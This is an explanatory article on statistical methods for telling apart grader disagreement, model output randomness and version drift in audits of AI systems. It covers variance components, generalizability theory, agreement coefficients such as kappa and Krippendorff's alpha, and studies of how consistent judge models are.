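# Separating Auditor Disagreement from Model Randomness in Audits of AI Systems

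## What an audit score is made of

An audit of an AI system is a structured test of its behavior. An auditor (a person, a team or an AI agent) chooses prompts, sends them to a model, collects the outputs and reports a conclusion. Often that conclusion is a failure rate, the share of outputs that break a rule, such as one against helping with a cyberattack. Regulators and outside auditors can use this rate to certify that a model meets a safety standard.

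Suppose two auditors test the same named model with the same 200 prompts. One reports 24 failures, or 12%, and the other reports 36, or 18%. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. The model may have answered the same prompt differently each time, as language models normally do. One auditor may grade more strictly than the other, or grade erratically. The provider may have changed the system between the two audits, or served the two auditors different systems on the same day. Several of these can happen together, and a reader can't tell which did from the two percentages alone.

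Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, opens with a team that ranks ten models, repeats the evaluation the next day and finds that the top two have swapped places. Only the wording around the questions, the random seed and the choice of annotators changed between the two runs.

### From the prompt to the output

A score begins with a prompt, and two audits use the same prompt only if the question format and model settings also match. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a model's responses shift with the format of a question, for instance between multiple choice and open-ended answers. Settings that an auditor leaves blank matter too. Some models accept an "effort" level that governs how much they reason before answering. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos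 5.2 migration guide*. An auditor who sets medium effort on Fable 5.2 and another who leaves it unset are running different tests, and neither gets an error message.

The prompt then reaches the served configuration, which is everything involved in answering a request. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), this includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text), tools, document retrieval, misuse filters, decoding settings, serving software and hardware. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's name. One name can also lead to different configurations at the same moment, depending on the user's region, account tier or the path the request takes.

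Filters are a good example because safety audits are so likely to trigger them. In Anthropic's apps, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that a flagged request goes to an Opus model by default, and the app labels the reply with the model that wrote it. Through the API, the interface that programs use, a blocked request returns a stop reason unless the customer has set up a switch to another model. Flagged subjects include offensive hacking and a large part of biology. On those prompts, an auditor using the app would be grading Opus, while one using the API would be grading refusals. The date of an audit also matters, since Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platform on August 6, 2026, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

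A model name is either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a name, usually containing a date, that the provider presents as a fixed version. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. For example, `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A name without a date can be either. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot.

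Anthropic promises to keep the weights constant for each model ID, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It names such an update as the most likely cause when a previously steady model starts to behave differently. So even with a snapshot, an auditor who trusts that promise can rule out little besides a change in weights.

Version drift is change over time in the behaviour users get from one model name. A hidden change is a change to the served configuration that the provider doesn't tell users about when it happens. Either can occur without the other. Google points its "latest" aliases to a new version at every release and gives two weeks' notice by email, so behaviour may drift without a hidden change. A provider that silently replaces a server component makes a hidden change, but this may not affect behaviour. Users often suspect hidden changes,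 as they did during the weeks of complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Such suspicions are hard to confirm or rule out from outside the provider.

Outputs vary even when the configuration is unchanged. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Each drawn token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so one different draw early in an answer can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

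Temperature is a setting that adjusts the token probabilities before the model draws a token. As a University of New Mexico tutorial illustrates, lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. A token with probability $p$ at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. For example, three candidate tokens at 60%, 30% and 10% move to about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and to about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. Near temperature zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. A seed is the starting number for the random draws, and reusing it should reproduce them.

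Output variance is how much an unchanged model's outputs differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. An auditor can suppress much of it by setting the temperature to zero, but many providers now don't allow that. Anthropic says to omit the temperature setting in calls to Claude Fable 5.2. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's forum, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings.

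Setting the temperature to zero would not make outputs identical, as Anthropic warns in its *Method* entry for the setting. One reason is numerical nondeterminism, which means differences in output that come from rounding and the order of arithmetic when the weights and prompt are unchanged. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the two texts diverge from there.

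Setting a seed reduces randomness in a model's outputs but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says a seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and describes a field called `system_fingerprint`, a code for the backend configuration that lets users notice changes on OpenAI's side. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* adds that the numerical configuration of its servers may change a few times a year, and that replies have a small chance of differing even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* page calls such differences "not uncommon". Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

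### From the output to the verdict

The next component is the grader, which assigns a verdict or score to one output. It can be a human rater, a program, an answer key or a judge model, which is a language model that receives the output together with grading instructions. Unlike an answer key, a judge model may give different verdicts on the same text, because it has a served configuration of its own, with its own sampling, alias and provider. Everything described in the previous section can therefore happen in the judge too. If an auditor repeats an audit after six months and the judge has changed, the audited model will seem to have drifted.

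Grader inconsistency means that one grader gives different verdicts on the same output at different times. Grader disagreement means that different graders give different verdicts on the same output. The grader offset is the stable part of that disagreement, which is how much stricter or more lenient one grader is on average. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge model scored the same outputs 0.075 higher on average than another.

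Graders can disagree about which outputs fail even when there is no offset between their totals. If two graders each mark 30 of 200 outputs as failures but share only 15 of them, they conflict on 30 outputs and still report the same 15% failure rate. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss this disagreement and be surprised if their totals differed on a new set of prompts. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes about a third of the variation in model-assigned scores to systematic differences between the scoring models, and nearly as much to differences specific to particular texts. The grading instructions also affect scores, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats a change of template or temperature as a change of evaluator.

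Finally, the auditor averages the verdicts, which involves choices such as how to count blocked requests. If the provider's filters block 40 of the 200 requests and 24 of the other 160 fail, the same outputs and verdicts give a failure rate of 12% when the auditor counts blocked requests as passes and 15% when the auditor excludes them.

### Random error and stable offsets

Some of these variations shrink as the auditor collects more data, and others stay exactly as large as they were. The arithmetic is short.

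The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For a verdict that is 1 (failure) with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance is $p(1-p)$. The standard error is the standard deviation that an average would show if the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times. For $n$ independent scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

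$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a failure rate of 15% and 200 outputs, that gives about 2.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many outputs.

When two independent sources of error, $X$ and $Y$, affect the same score, their variances add. If both are measured from their means, the variance of their sum is the average of $(X+Y)^2 = X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY$. Because the sources are independent, $XY$ averages to zero, which leaves the two variances. Standard deviations do not add this way. If the two errors have standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, their sum has a standard deviation of 5. Eliminating the smaller error only reduces the total to 4, while eliminating the larger reduces it to 3, so an auditor's effort is usually best spent on the largest source.

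The same rule applies to the gap between the two auditors. Each auditor's score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 6-point gap is 1.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in eleven.

But that calculation assumes each auditor drew a fresh set of prompts, and these two used the same set, so only variation between repeated runs of the same prompt should count. Suppose that 140 of the prompts never produce a failure, the other 60 produce one half the time, and the grader is perfectly consistent. The expected failure rate is still 15%, but the standard error of the difference falls to 2.7 points, and a gap of at least 6 points would occur by chance about one time in 35. If every prompt failed either always or never, randomness in the model's outputs couldn't explain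 any gap. Interpreting a 6-point gap therefore requires knowing how often each prompt fails, which the two overall percentages don't show.

The square-root rule also assumes that errors are independent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly when it averages over 650 questions. The rule fails when errors share a cause. For example, a judge that misreads one clause of its instructions will misgrade every output to which the clause applies, and averaging over more of those outputs doesn't reduce the error.

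An offset is the extreme case, an error that every score shares. Stanford AIMS Lab compares it to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high: perfectly consistent, and wrong. Write $b$ for the grader's offset, $\sigma_o^2$ for the output variance and $\sigma_g^2$ for the variance that comes from grader inconsistency. If the auditor collects $n$ outputs and grades each one $r$ times, the expected squared error of the average is approximately

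$$b^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_o^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{r}\right).$$

Grading each output more times shrinks only the last term, and grading more outputs shrinks everything inside the brackets, but neither changes the offset $b$. If $b$ is 4 points, an auditor who goes from 200 outputs to 20,000 cuts the standard error from about 2.5 points to 0.25, but the score is still 4 points off, and the narrower interval is centered on the wrong number.

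Graders can differ over what the rule means, so it may be unclear what an offset should be measured from. The two auditors don't need to settle this yet, because the gap between their results depends only on the difference between their graders' offsets. An offset stays constant only while the grader stays the same. Across many graders, offsets vary and partly cancel, unless the graders share a bias.

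Version drift acts much like an offset within a single audit. All the outputs an auditor collects on a given day may come from that day's configuration, so by collecting more of them the auditor learns more about the system on that day but nothing about how it behaved last month.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Source of the gap | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance | More outputs for each prompt | Grading the stored outputs again |
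| Numerical nondeterminism | More outputs, or control over software and hardware where the auditor runs the weights | Fixing the seed alone |
| Grader inconsistency | Several gradings of each output, clearer instructions | A lower temperature on the audited model |
| Grader offset | Calibrating the graders on a shared set of outputs | More outputs |
| Version drift or hidden change | A new audit of the current configuration | More gradings of the old outputs |

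An auditor who picks the wrong row spends effort on work that cannot help. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a team that adds test items when its problem is disagreement among raters. The error can also end up in published descriptions of a model. For example, *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to rephrased prompts that researchers had attributed to language models came from how the researchers scored the answers.

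Hosted models make the diagnosis harder because the evidence may be gone. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that when a second team fails to reproduce a finding, it cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the methods differed or the system changed under the same name. Estimating how much each source contributes requires a study designed for that purpose. Without one, the two auditors might average their results and report 15%, but that figure may not describe any version of the model if the provider changed it between their audits.

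## What measurement theory says can be separated

Methods for separating the causes of disagreement between two measurements predate language models. Psychologists developed them for exams and interviews, and engineers for checking machine parts. Both groups settled on much the same design: several people measure the same things several times, and the variation within each person's measurements is compared with the variation between people.

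The psychologists' version is generalizability theory. Older test theory treated a score as a true score plus a single term for all error, $X = T + E$. Generalizability theory uses a separate term for each source of error, $X = T + E_1 + E_2 + \cdots$ (NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory*, 2025, a set of slides from a US association of testing specialists). Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first article on the theory in 1963 and the standard monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the main later textbook.

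Generalizability theory treats any score as one of many that would have served equally well. Shavelson and Webb's (1981) review, *Generalizability Theory*, quotes Cronbach and colleagues' definition of the ideal score, which they call the universe score, as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". For an audit, this would be the model's average over all the prompts, outputs and graders that the auditor would accept. Someone has to decide which ones are acceptable. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters of essays, and another who wants high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but they are measuring different quantities. Two auditors who would accept different graders are also measuring different quantities, so collecting more data will not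 reconcile their results.

Factories use gauge repeatability and reproducibility studies, in which several operators each measure the same parts several times. ASTM's *E2782*, an industrial standard, equates repeatability with equipment variation and reproducibility with variation between operators who measure identical items. If we treat outputs as the parts and graders as the operators, repeatability corresponds to grader inconsistency and reproducibility to grader disagreement. However, NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization*, a US government handbook, warns that official standards define "reproducibility" in ways that don't always match, and itself uses the word for day-to-day variation. An audit report that gives a reproducibility figure should therefore state what the auditor repeated.

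### What a single pass can't show

For an audit, the full list of terms is

$$X = \mu + \text{prompt} + \text{output} + \text{grader} + \text{interaction} + \text{regrading noise}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The prompt term is how far this prompt's average lies from the mean, and the output term is how far this particular output lies from its prompt's average. The grader term is the grader's offset. The interaction is any extra strictness or leniency that this grader shows toward this output, beyond the offset. Regrading noise is the effect of grader inconsistency. If the terms are independent, their variances add:

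$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{output}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}} + \sigma^2_{\text{regrade}}.$$

Each term on the right is a variance component. A component is identifiable if enough data of the kind collected would determine its value. In the simplest audit, one grader scores one output for each prompt, once. The grader's offset is then the same in every score and becomes part of the mean. The other four terms all change from one prompt to the next, so the auditor sees only their sum.

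Pass/fail verdicts show how complete the confusion is. Suppose 15% of verdicts are failures. Their variance is $0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.1275$, and at least three quite different situations produce it:

| What is happening | Prompt | Output | Regrading noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of prompts always fail, the rest never do | 0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 30% of prompts fail half the time, the rest never do | 0.0525 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.1275 |
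| All outputs are equally borderline and the grader flags 15% at random | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

With one verdict per prompt, these three audits look the same. A rerun with fresh outputs would give the same verdicts only in the first. If the auditor instead regrades the stored outputs, the verdicts change only in the third. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly proves that when a benchmark has one trial for each model and question, no statistical method can distinguish a model's particular weakness on that question from an unlucky draw.

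Different repetitions expose different terms:

| What the auditor repeats | What stays the same | What the spread contains |
|---|---|---|
| The grading | Output and grader | Regrading noise |
| The grader | Output | Grader offset, interaction, regrading noise |
| The output | Prompt and grader | Output variance, interaction, regrading noise |
| The prompt | Grader | Everything except the grader offset |

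Only regrading isolates a term directly. The auditor has to combine repetitions to get the other terms by subtraction. For example, the same graders have to score several outputs to separate a grader's offset from the interaction, because the offset is the part that stays the same across outputs. They also have to repeat at least some of those gradings to separate the interaction from regrading noise.

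The formula applies only when all outputs came from one served configuration, so an audit that spans two dates needs another term for the date. If an auditor graded March's outputs in March and June's in June, they could not separate a change in the model from a change in the judge. The auditor can remove the judge's part by grading both sets together in June. This requires saved March outputs, because it is usually impossible to collect new ones once the provider has replaced the March configuration.

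### A worked example

In this invented example, two graders score three outputs from a single prompt, and each grader scores every output twice on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1, 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 8 | 5 |
| Grader B | 2, 4 | 8, 8 | 10, 10 | 7 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 6 |

The example has only one prompt, so the prompt's effect is part of the mean and the auditor cannot estimate it separately. For each of the other terms, the auditor computes a mean square, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that are free to vary). The sum counts each squared deviation once for every grading it applies to.

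*Regrading noise.* Three pairs of scores, (1, 3), (6, 8) and (2, 4), differ by 2 points, so each score is 1 point from its pair's mean. The scores within each of the other three pairs are equal. The squared deviations sum to 6. Each of the six pairs has one degree of freedom, so the mean square is 6/6 = 1.

*Interaction.* Grader B averages 2 points more than grader A. If that offset were the only difference between them, A's average for each output would be 1 below the output's mean and B's would be 1 above, giving 1.5, 6 and 7.5 for A and 3.5, 8 and 9.5 for B. The actual averages are 2, 6 and 7 for A and 3, 8 and 10 for B. Four of the six differ from the expected values by half a point, and the squares of these differences sum to 1. Each average covers two gradings, so the sum of squares is 2. Dividing by the two degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 1 again.

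Each of the two graders' means covers six gradings and lies 1 point from the overall mean of 6. The sum of squares for graders is therefore 6 × 1² + 6 × 1² = 12. With one degree of freedom, the mean square is also 12.

The three output means lie 3.5 below, 1 above and 2.5 above the overall mean, and each averages four gradings. The sum of squares for outputs is therefore $4 \times (12.25 + 1 + 6.25) = 78$. With two degrees of freedom, the mean square is $78 / 2 = 39$.

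These mean squares are not yet the components. Two equally strict graders would still have slightly different averages, because noise and interaction don't cancel completely over six gradings. The mean square for graders includes that leftover. On average, over many studies of this size,

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[MS_{\text{regrade}}] &= \sigma^2_{\text{regrade}} \\
E[MS_{\text{int}}] &= \sigma^2_{\text{regrade}} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{int}} \\
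E[MS_{\text{grader}}] &= \sigma^2_{\text{regrade}} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{int}} + 6\sigma^2_{\text{grader}} \\
E[MS_{\text{output}}] &= \sigma^2_{\text{regrade}} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{int}} + 4\sigma^2_{\text{output}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The multipliers are the numbers of gradings behind each average. Setting the observed values equal to the expected ones and solving from the top gives

$$
\hat\sigma^2_{\text{regrade}} = 1.0, \quad
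\hat\sigma^2_{\text{int}} = \tfrac{1-1}{2} = 0, \quad
\hat\sigma^2_{\text{grader}} = \tfrac{12-1}{6} = 1.83, \quad
\hat\sigma^2_{\text{output}} = \tfrac{39-1}{4} = 9.5.
$$

The half-point misses are real, but regrading noise alone would produce misses of that size, so the estimated interaction is zero. About 77% of the total variance of 12.33 comes from differences among the outputs, 15% from the graders' offsets and 8% from regrading noise.

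In generalizability theory, this first stage is called a G study. The auditor uses its components to plan later measurements, called D studies (for "decision"). Brennan's rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions the plan averages over. Suppose the auditor wants the model's average score on this prompt, across all its possible outputs and all graders of this kind, and can collect only four gradings.

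| Plan | Output | Grader | Regrading noise | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader scores one output four times | 9.500 | 1.833 | 0.250 | 11.58 |
| One grader scores four outputs once each | 2.375 | 1.833 | 0.250 | 4.46 |
| Two graders score two outputs each | 2.375 | 0.917 | 0.250 | 3.54 |

A single grading has a variance of 12.33, so the three extra regradings in the first plan reduce it by only 6%. Spreading the four gradings over four outputs reduces it by nearly two thirds, and a second grader helps a little more. This ranking would hold even if the estimates were wrong, because using four outputs instead of one, or two graders instead of one, never increases the variance. The estimates matter for judging whether the improvement justifies the cost, which may be high for a second human grader.

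### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates from twelve numbers are very imprecise. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of estimated components the theory's Achilles heel, and give a formula for it. If an estimate is a combination of mean squares divided by a constant $c$, its sampling variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\sigma^2) \approx \frac{2}{c^2} \sum \frac{MS^2}{df},$$

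where the sum runs over the mean squares used and $df$ is the degrees of freedom of each. In the example, the output component has a standard error of about 9.8 on an estimate of 9.5. The grader component is 1.83 with a standard error of 2.8, and regrading noise is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.6. The formula assumes roughly normal scores, so even these standard errors are guesses.

Splitting the data shows the same thing. An auditor who had only the first score in each pair would estimate the output component at 11.7 and the grader component at 2.3. With only the second scores, the estimates would be 7.7 and 1.3. In both cases, the auditor would get a single estimate for the interaction and regrading noise combined, because no grader would have scored the same output twice.

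More outputs would improve the estimate of the output component but not that of the grader component, which depends on the number of graders. With two graders, the grader estimate has one degree of freedom. Reducing its standard error to about a fifth of the component's value would take roughly fifty graders, and few audits have more than a handful. Shavelson and Webb point out that estimates also generally become less stable as a design includes more facets, their word for sources of variation such as graders or dates.

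The subtraction can also produce a negative variance estimate. If the misses in the example had been slightly smaller, the estimate for the interaction would have been negative. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with zero, which is sensible but biases the result. A Bayesian analysis rules out negative values and gives a range of plausible values for each component, though that range will be wide with so few graders.

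### Crossed and nested designs

The worked example has a crossed design, in which both graders scored the same outputs. The last plan in the table has a nested design, in which each grader scores two outputs that the other doesn't. That plan gives the most precise average of the three, but it is a poor way to find out whether the graders differ.

In the example's nested plan, the difference between the two graders' averages has a variance of 14.2, and the graders' offsets account for only 26% of it. Most of the rest comes from which outputs each grader happened to get. If both graders instead score the same two outputs, which also takes four gradings, the differences between outputs cancel out and the offsets account for 79% of the variance.

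Brennan reaches a similar conclusion with essays. When each essay prompt has its own raters (a nested design), the raters' general strictness and their strictness on that prompt are "completely confounded", and no later analysis can separate them. Yet with two ratings for each of three prompts, the nested design measures the writers slightly more reliably than a crossed design, in which the same raters score every prompt (a coefficient of 0.76 against 0.74), because it averages over six raters rather than two. Brennan favors a crossed design for the first study because the investigator can use its results to plan the widest range of later designs. For auditors, this means having all graders score a shared set of outputs before dividing up the work.

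Stored transcripts suit crossed designs well because graders can read them repeatedly without changing them. When an auditor converses with the model instead, each message depends on the model's last reply. The auditor therefore helps produce the outputs, and a second auditor who starts again will get different ones, which confounds auditor and output. Destructive testing has the same problem, since a part crushed to measure its strength can't be crushed again. NIST's handbook says that destructive tests are difficult to characterize. Minitab's *What are destructive tests?*, a help page for statistical software, describes the usual workaround of giving operators different parts from one batch and assuming the parts are nearly identical. If they aren't, differences between parts hide the measurement error.

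The audit equivalent of a batch is a set of fresh conversations with one served configuration. The model's outputs vary too much for these conversations to be treated as identical, so we can learn almost nothing about the auditors from one conversation each. If each auditor holds many conversations, an analyst can compare the spread between auditors with the spread within each auditor's conversations. The auditors should also work at the same time, or a change in the model could look like a difference in their skill.

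A study of disaster survivors, described by Shavelson and Webb, shows why this matters. Two interviewers each interviewed 20 survivors, and two raters then scored every interview for psychiatric symptoms such as anxiety. For anxiety, the variance component for real differences among survivors was 1.84. The component for the interaction between survivor and interviewer was almost as large, at 1.82, but the component for the interaction between survivor and rater was only 0.27. A survivor's anxiety score therefore depended much more on who conducted the interview than on who rated it.

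Each interviewer in the study saw each survivor once, so the 1.82 includes any difference between what a survivor would have told the same interviewer on two occasions. Separating out that difference would have required a second interview by the same person. Conversational audits share this ambiguity. If two auditors each hold one conversation with a model on a given subject, better grading won't show whether a gap between their results comes from their questioning or the model's randomness.

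### Fixed and random graders

Measurement theory also separates fixed graders from random ones. A grader is random if the auditor would have accepted another from the same pool, and fixed if a repeat of the audit would use the same one. This distinction changes the error bars but not the scores. In the plan where one grader scores four outputs, the variance is 4.46 if the grader is random. If the grader is fixed, the grader's offset no longer counts as error and the variance falls to 2.63, but the result describes only how that grader would score the model.

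The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores, excluding errors that affect everyone equally, that comes from real differences between the people tested. In Brennan's example, it rises from 0.74 to 0.88, with no improvement to the test, when the investigator treats the essay prompts as fixed. It rises because the question is now only about scores on those particular prompts.

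Human graders recruited from a large pool are naturally treated as a random factor, but judge models are harder to classify. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but judge models as fixed, because researchers choose judges deliberately and don't usually want conclusions about a wider population of models. Its confidence intervals still allow for a change of judge. When the question concerns only the judges used, these nominal 95% intervals are too wide, and in simulations they contained the right answer 99% to 100% of the time.

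Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, take a middle course. Each judge has a fixed offset, but the auditor draws $K$ judges at random from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$. If $\sigma^2_\gamma$ is the variance of the offsets in the pool, the amount left in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K} \cdot \frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}.$$

With two judges from a pool of five, 37.5% of the offset variance remains, compared with 50% for two judges from an unlimited pool. If the auditor uses all five judges, none remains, so it can be worth rotating through the whole pool.

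When two auditors have chosen their judges separately, treating each judge as fixed is misleading. Each auditor can then report a narrow interval that leaves out the judge's offset, but the difference between the two offsets still contributes to the gap between their results, and readers may mistake it for a change in the model. It is better to estimate that difference directly. Two graders are enough to estimate how much those two differ, though far too few to estimate how much graders vary in general. In the worked example, grader B scores 2 points higher than grader A, with a standard error of about 0.6, and more shared outputs would make this estimate more precise.

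### Agreement coefficients

Audit reports are more likely to give a single coefficient of agreement between graders than variance components. The common coefficients all combine several sources of variation.

Cohen's kappa applies to two graders who assign categories such as pass and fail. If $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random at their own usual rates, then

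$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose one grader flags 24 of 200 outputs and another flags the same 24 plus 12 more. They agree on 94% of outputs, chance agreement is 74.3%, and kappa is 0.77. They disagree only because the second grader is stricter, and their failure rates are 12% and 18%. If both graders instead flag 30 outputs, with 24 in common, they again agree on 94% and kappa is 0.76, but their failure rates are identical. Kappa is therefore nearly the same whether or not a difference between graders could explain a 6-point gap between two audits.

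Kappa also depends on how common failures are. For example, two graders might each catch 90% of real failures and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable outputs, making their mistakes independently.

| Real failure rate | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.3% | 50.1% | 0.72 |
| 6% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 0.13 |

The graders are equally good in every row, and their raw agreement even rises slightly, but kappa falls sharply. When almost everything passes, two graders would agree most of the time by chance, and there is little real variation left for them to agree about. Safety audits are often in this range. In Messing's data from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, 94% of the responses were safe. The low kappa partly reflects a real problem, because at a failure rate of 1%, about 85% of each grader's flags are false alarms, so a single flag is weak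 evidence of a failure. But when two audits have different failure rates, a lower kappa in one doesn't show that its graders were worse. Publishing the counts behind the coefficient (both flag, only one flags, neither flags) would let readers distinguish worse graders from a different failure rate.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

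$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, can be computed when some gradings are missing, and can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. In the worked example, treating each output's four scores as though they came from four graders and using squared differences gives an alpha of 0.75. That figure combines the offset between graders with regrading noise, so the auditor could not use it to decide whether to calibrate the graders or have each of them score everything twice.

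The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that comes from real differences among the things measured. Field (2005), in *Intraclass Correlation*, contrasts it with ordinary correlation, which relates measurements of different kinds, such as attractiveness and career success. Ordinary correlation ignores offsets, so it is 0.996 between the two graders' average scores for the three outputs, even though grader B is 2 points more generous. The intraclass correlation for a single grading is $9.5/12.33 = 0.77$ if offsets count as error and $9.5/10.5 = 0.90$ if they don't. The first version suits an audit that reports a failure rate or compares a score with a threshold. The second is enough for ranking outputs scored by the same grader. Unless a report names the version it used, readers can't tell whether differences in the graders' strictness counted as error.

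Both versions also depend on how much the outputs vary in quality, for the same reason that kappa depends on the failure rate. If the outputs in the example had varied less, with an output component of 1 rather than 9.5, the stricter version would have been 0.26 instead of 0.77, with no change in the graders.

### A bias that all graders share

No analysis of this kind can detect an error that every grader makes. If all graders score $b$ points too high, every score contains $\mu + b$, and nothing in the data separates the two. Subtracting 1 point from all twelve scores in the worked example changes no mean square, so every component stays the same. Zhu and colleagues' model has the same limit because it defines the judges' offsets to sum to zero over the pool. Using every judge therefore removes their biases relative to one another but leaves any bias they share.

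A shared error may also affect only some outputs. If all the graders mistake polite refusals for compliance, those refusals will get consistently wrong scores. The analysis will count the resulting spread as differences among outputs, and the agreement coefficients can even go up. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about judge models that favor whichever answer they see first. Two judges with this bias can agree closely, and neither measuring agreement nor repeating the judgments will reveal it. Swapping the order of the answers will, because a biased judge then changes its choice.

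Apart from such special tests, finding a shared bias requires something outside the group of graders. NIST lists several methods for laboratories, including calibration by a reference laboratory and sending out samples of known value for blind measurement. An auditor can imitate the blind samples by mixing in outputs with established verdicts. Those verdicts are hard to establish, since no reference laboratory exists for deciding whether a reply gives meaningful help with a cyberattack. NIST accepts that a reference may rest on agreement among the participants, and for most safety rules an auditor will have to settle for that. The auditor would then be measuring bias against the judgment of a named group of experts, who may share a bias of their own.

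## Experiments that grade the same outputs again

The most direct way to test a grader is to store a set of outputs and grade them twice. Because the outputs are fixed, any change in the verdicts must come from the grading, not from the model's randomness or an update by its provider. Having the same grader repeat the work measures inconsistency, while having a different grader do the second round measures disagreement plus some inconsistency.

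The two auditors who found 24 and 36 failures could run this test by exchanging transcripts. If the first auditor's grader counts about 24 failures in both sets of outputs and the second auditor's grader counts about 36 in both, the gap comes from the graders. If both graders count about 24 in one set and 36 in the other, the gap comes from the outputs.

The two rounds should be close together, because an update to a judge model between them would look like inconsistency. Anchor sets are the exception, because auditors regrade these stored outputs at intervals to detect such updates.

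### One judge, several runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judge models three times each on stored outputs, with identical prompts and settings. They used three benchmarks. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. In SummEval, it scores summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In MT-Bench, it reads two chatbots' answers in a conversation and picks the better one or declares a tie. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs, for which 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement, was:

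| Judge model | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges were fairly consistent about coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent about fluency. Because a judge's consistency varies by criterion, auditors have to measure it on their own rules and outputs.

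Qwen3 was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. In the other 38.7%, at least one run differed from the other two, so at least two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed. On average, then, a pair of runs disagreed on at least 26% of comparisons.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* covers far fewer items with far more repetitions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. The paper defines a question's flip rate as the share of trials that went against the most common verdict:

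$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}.$$

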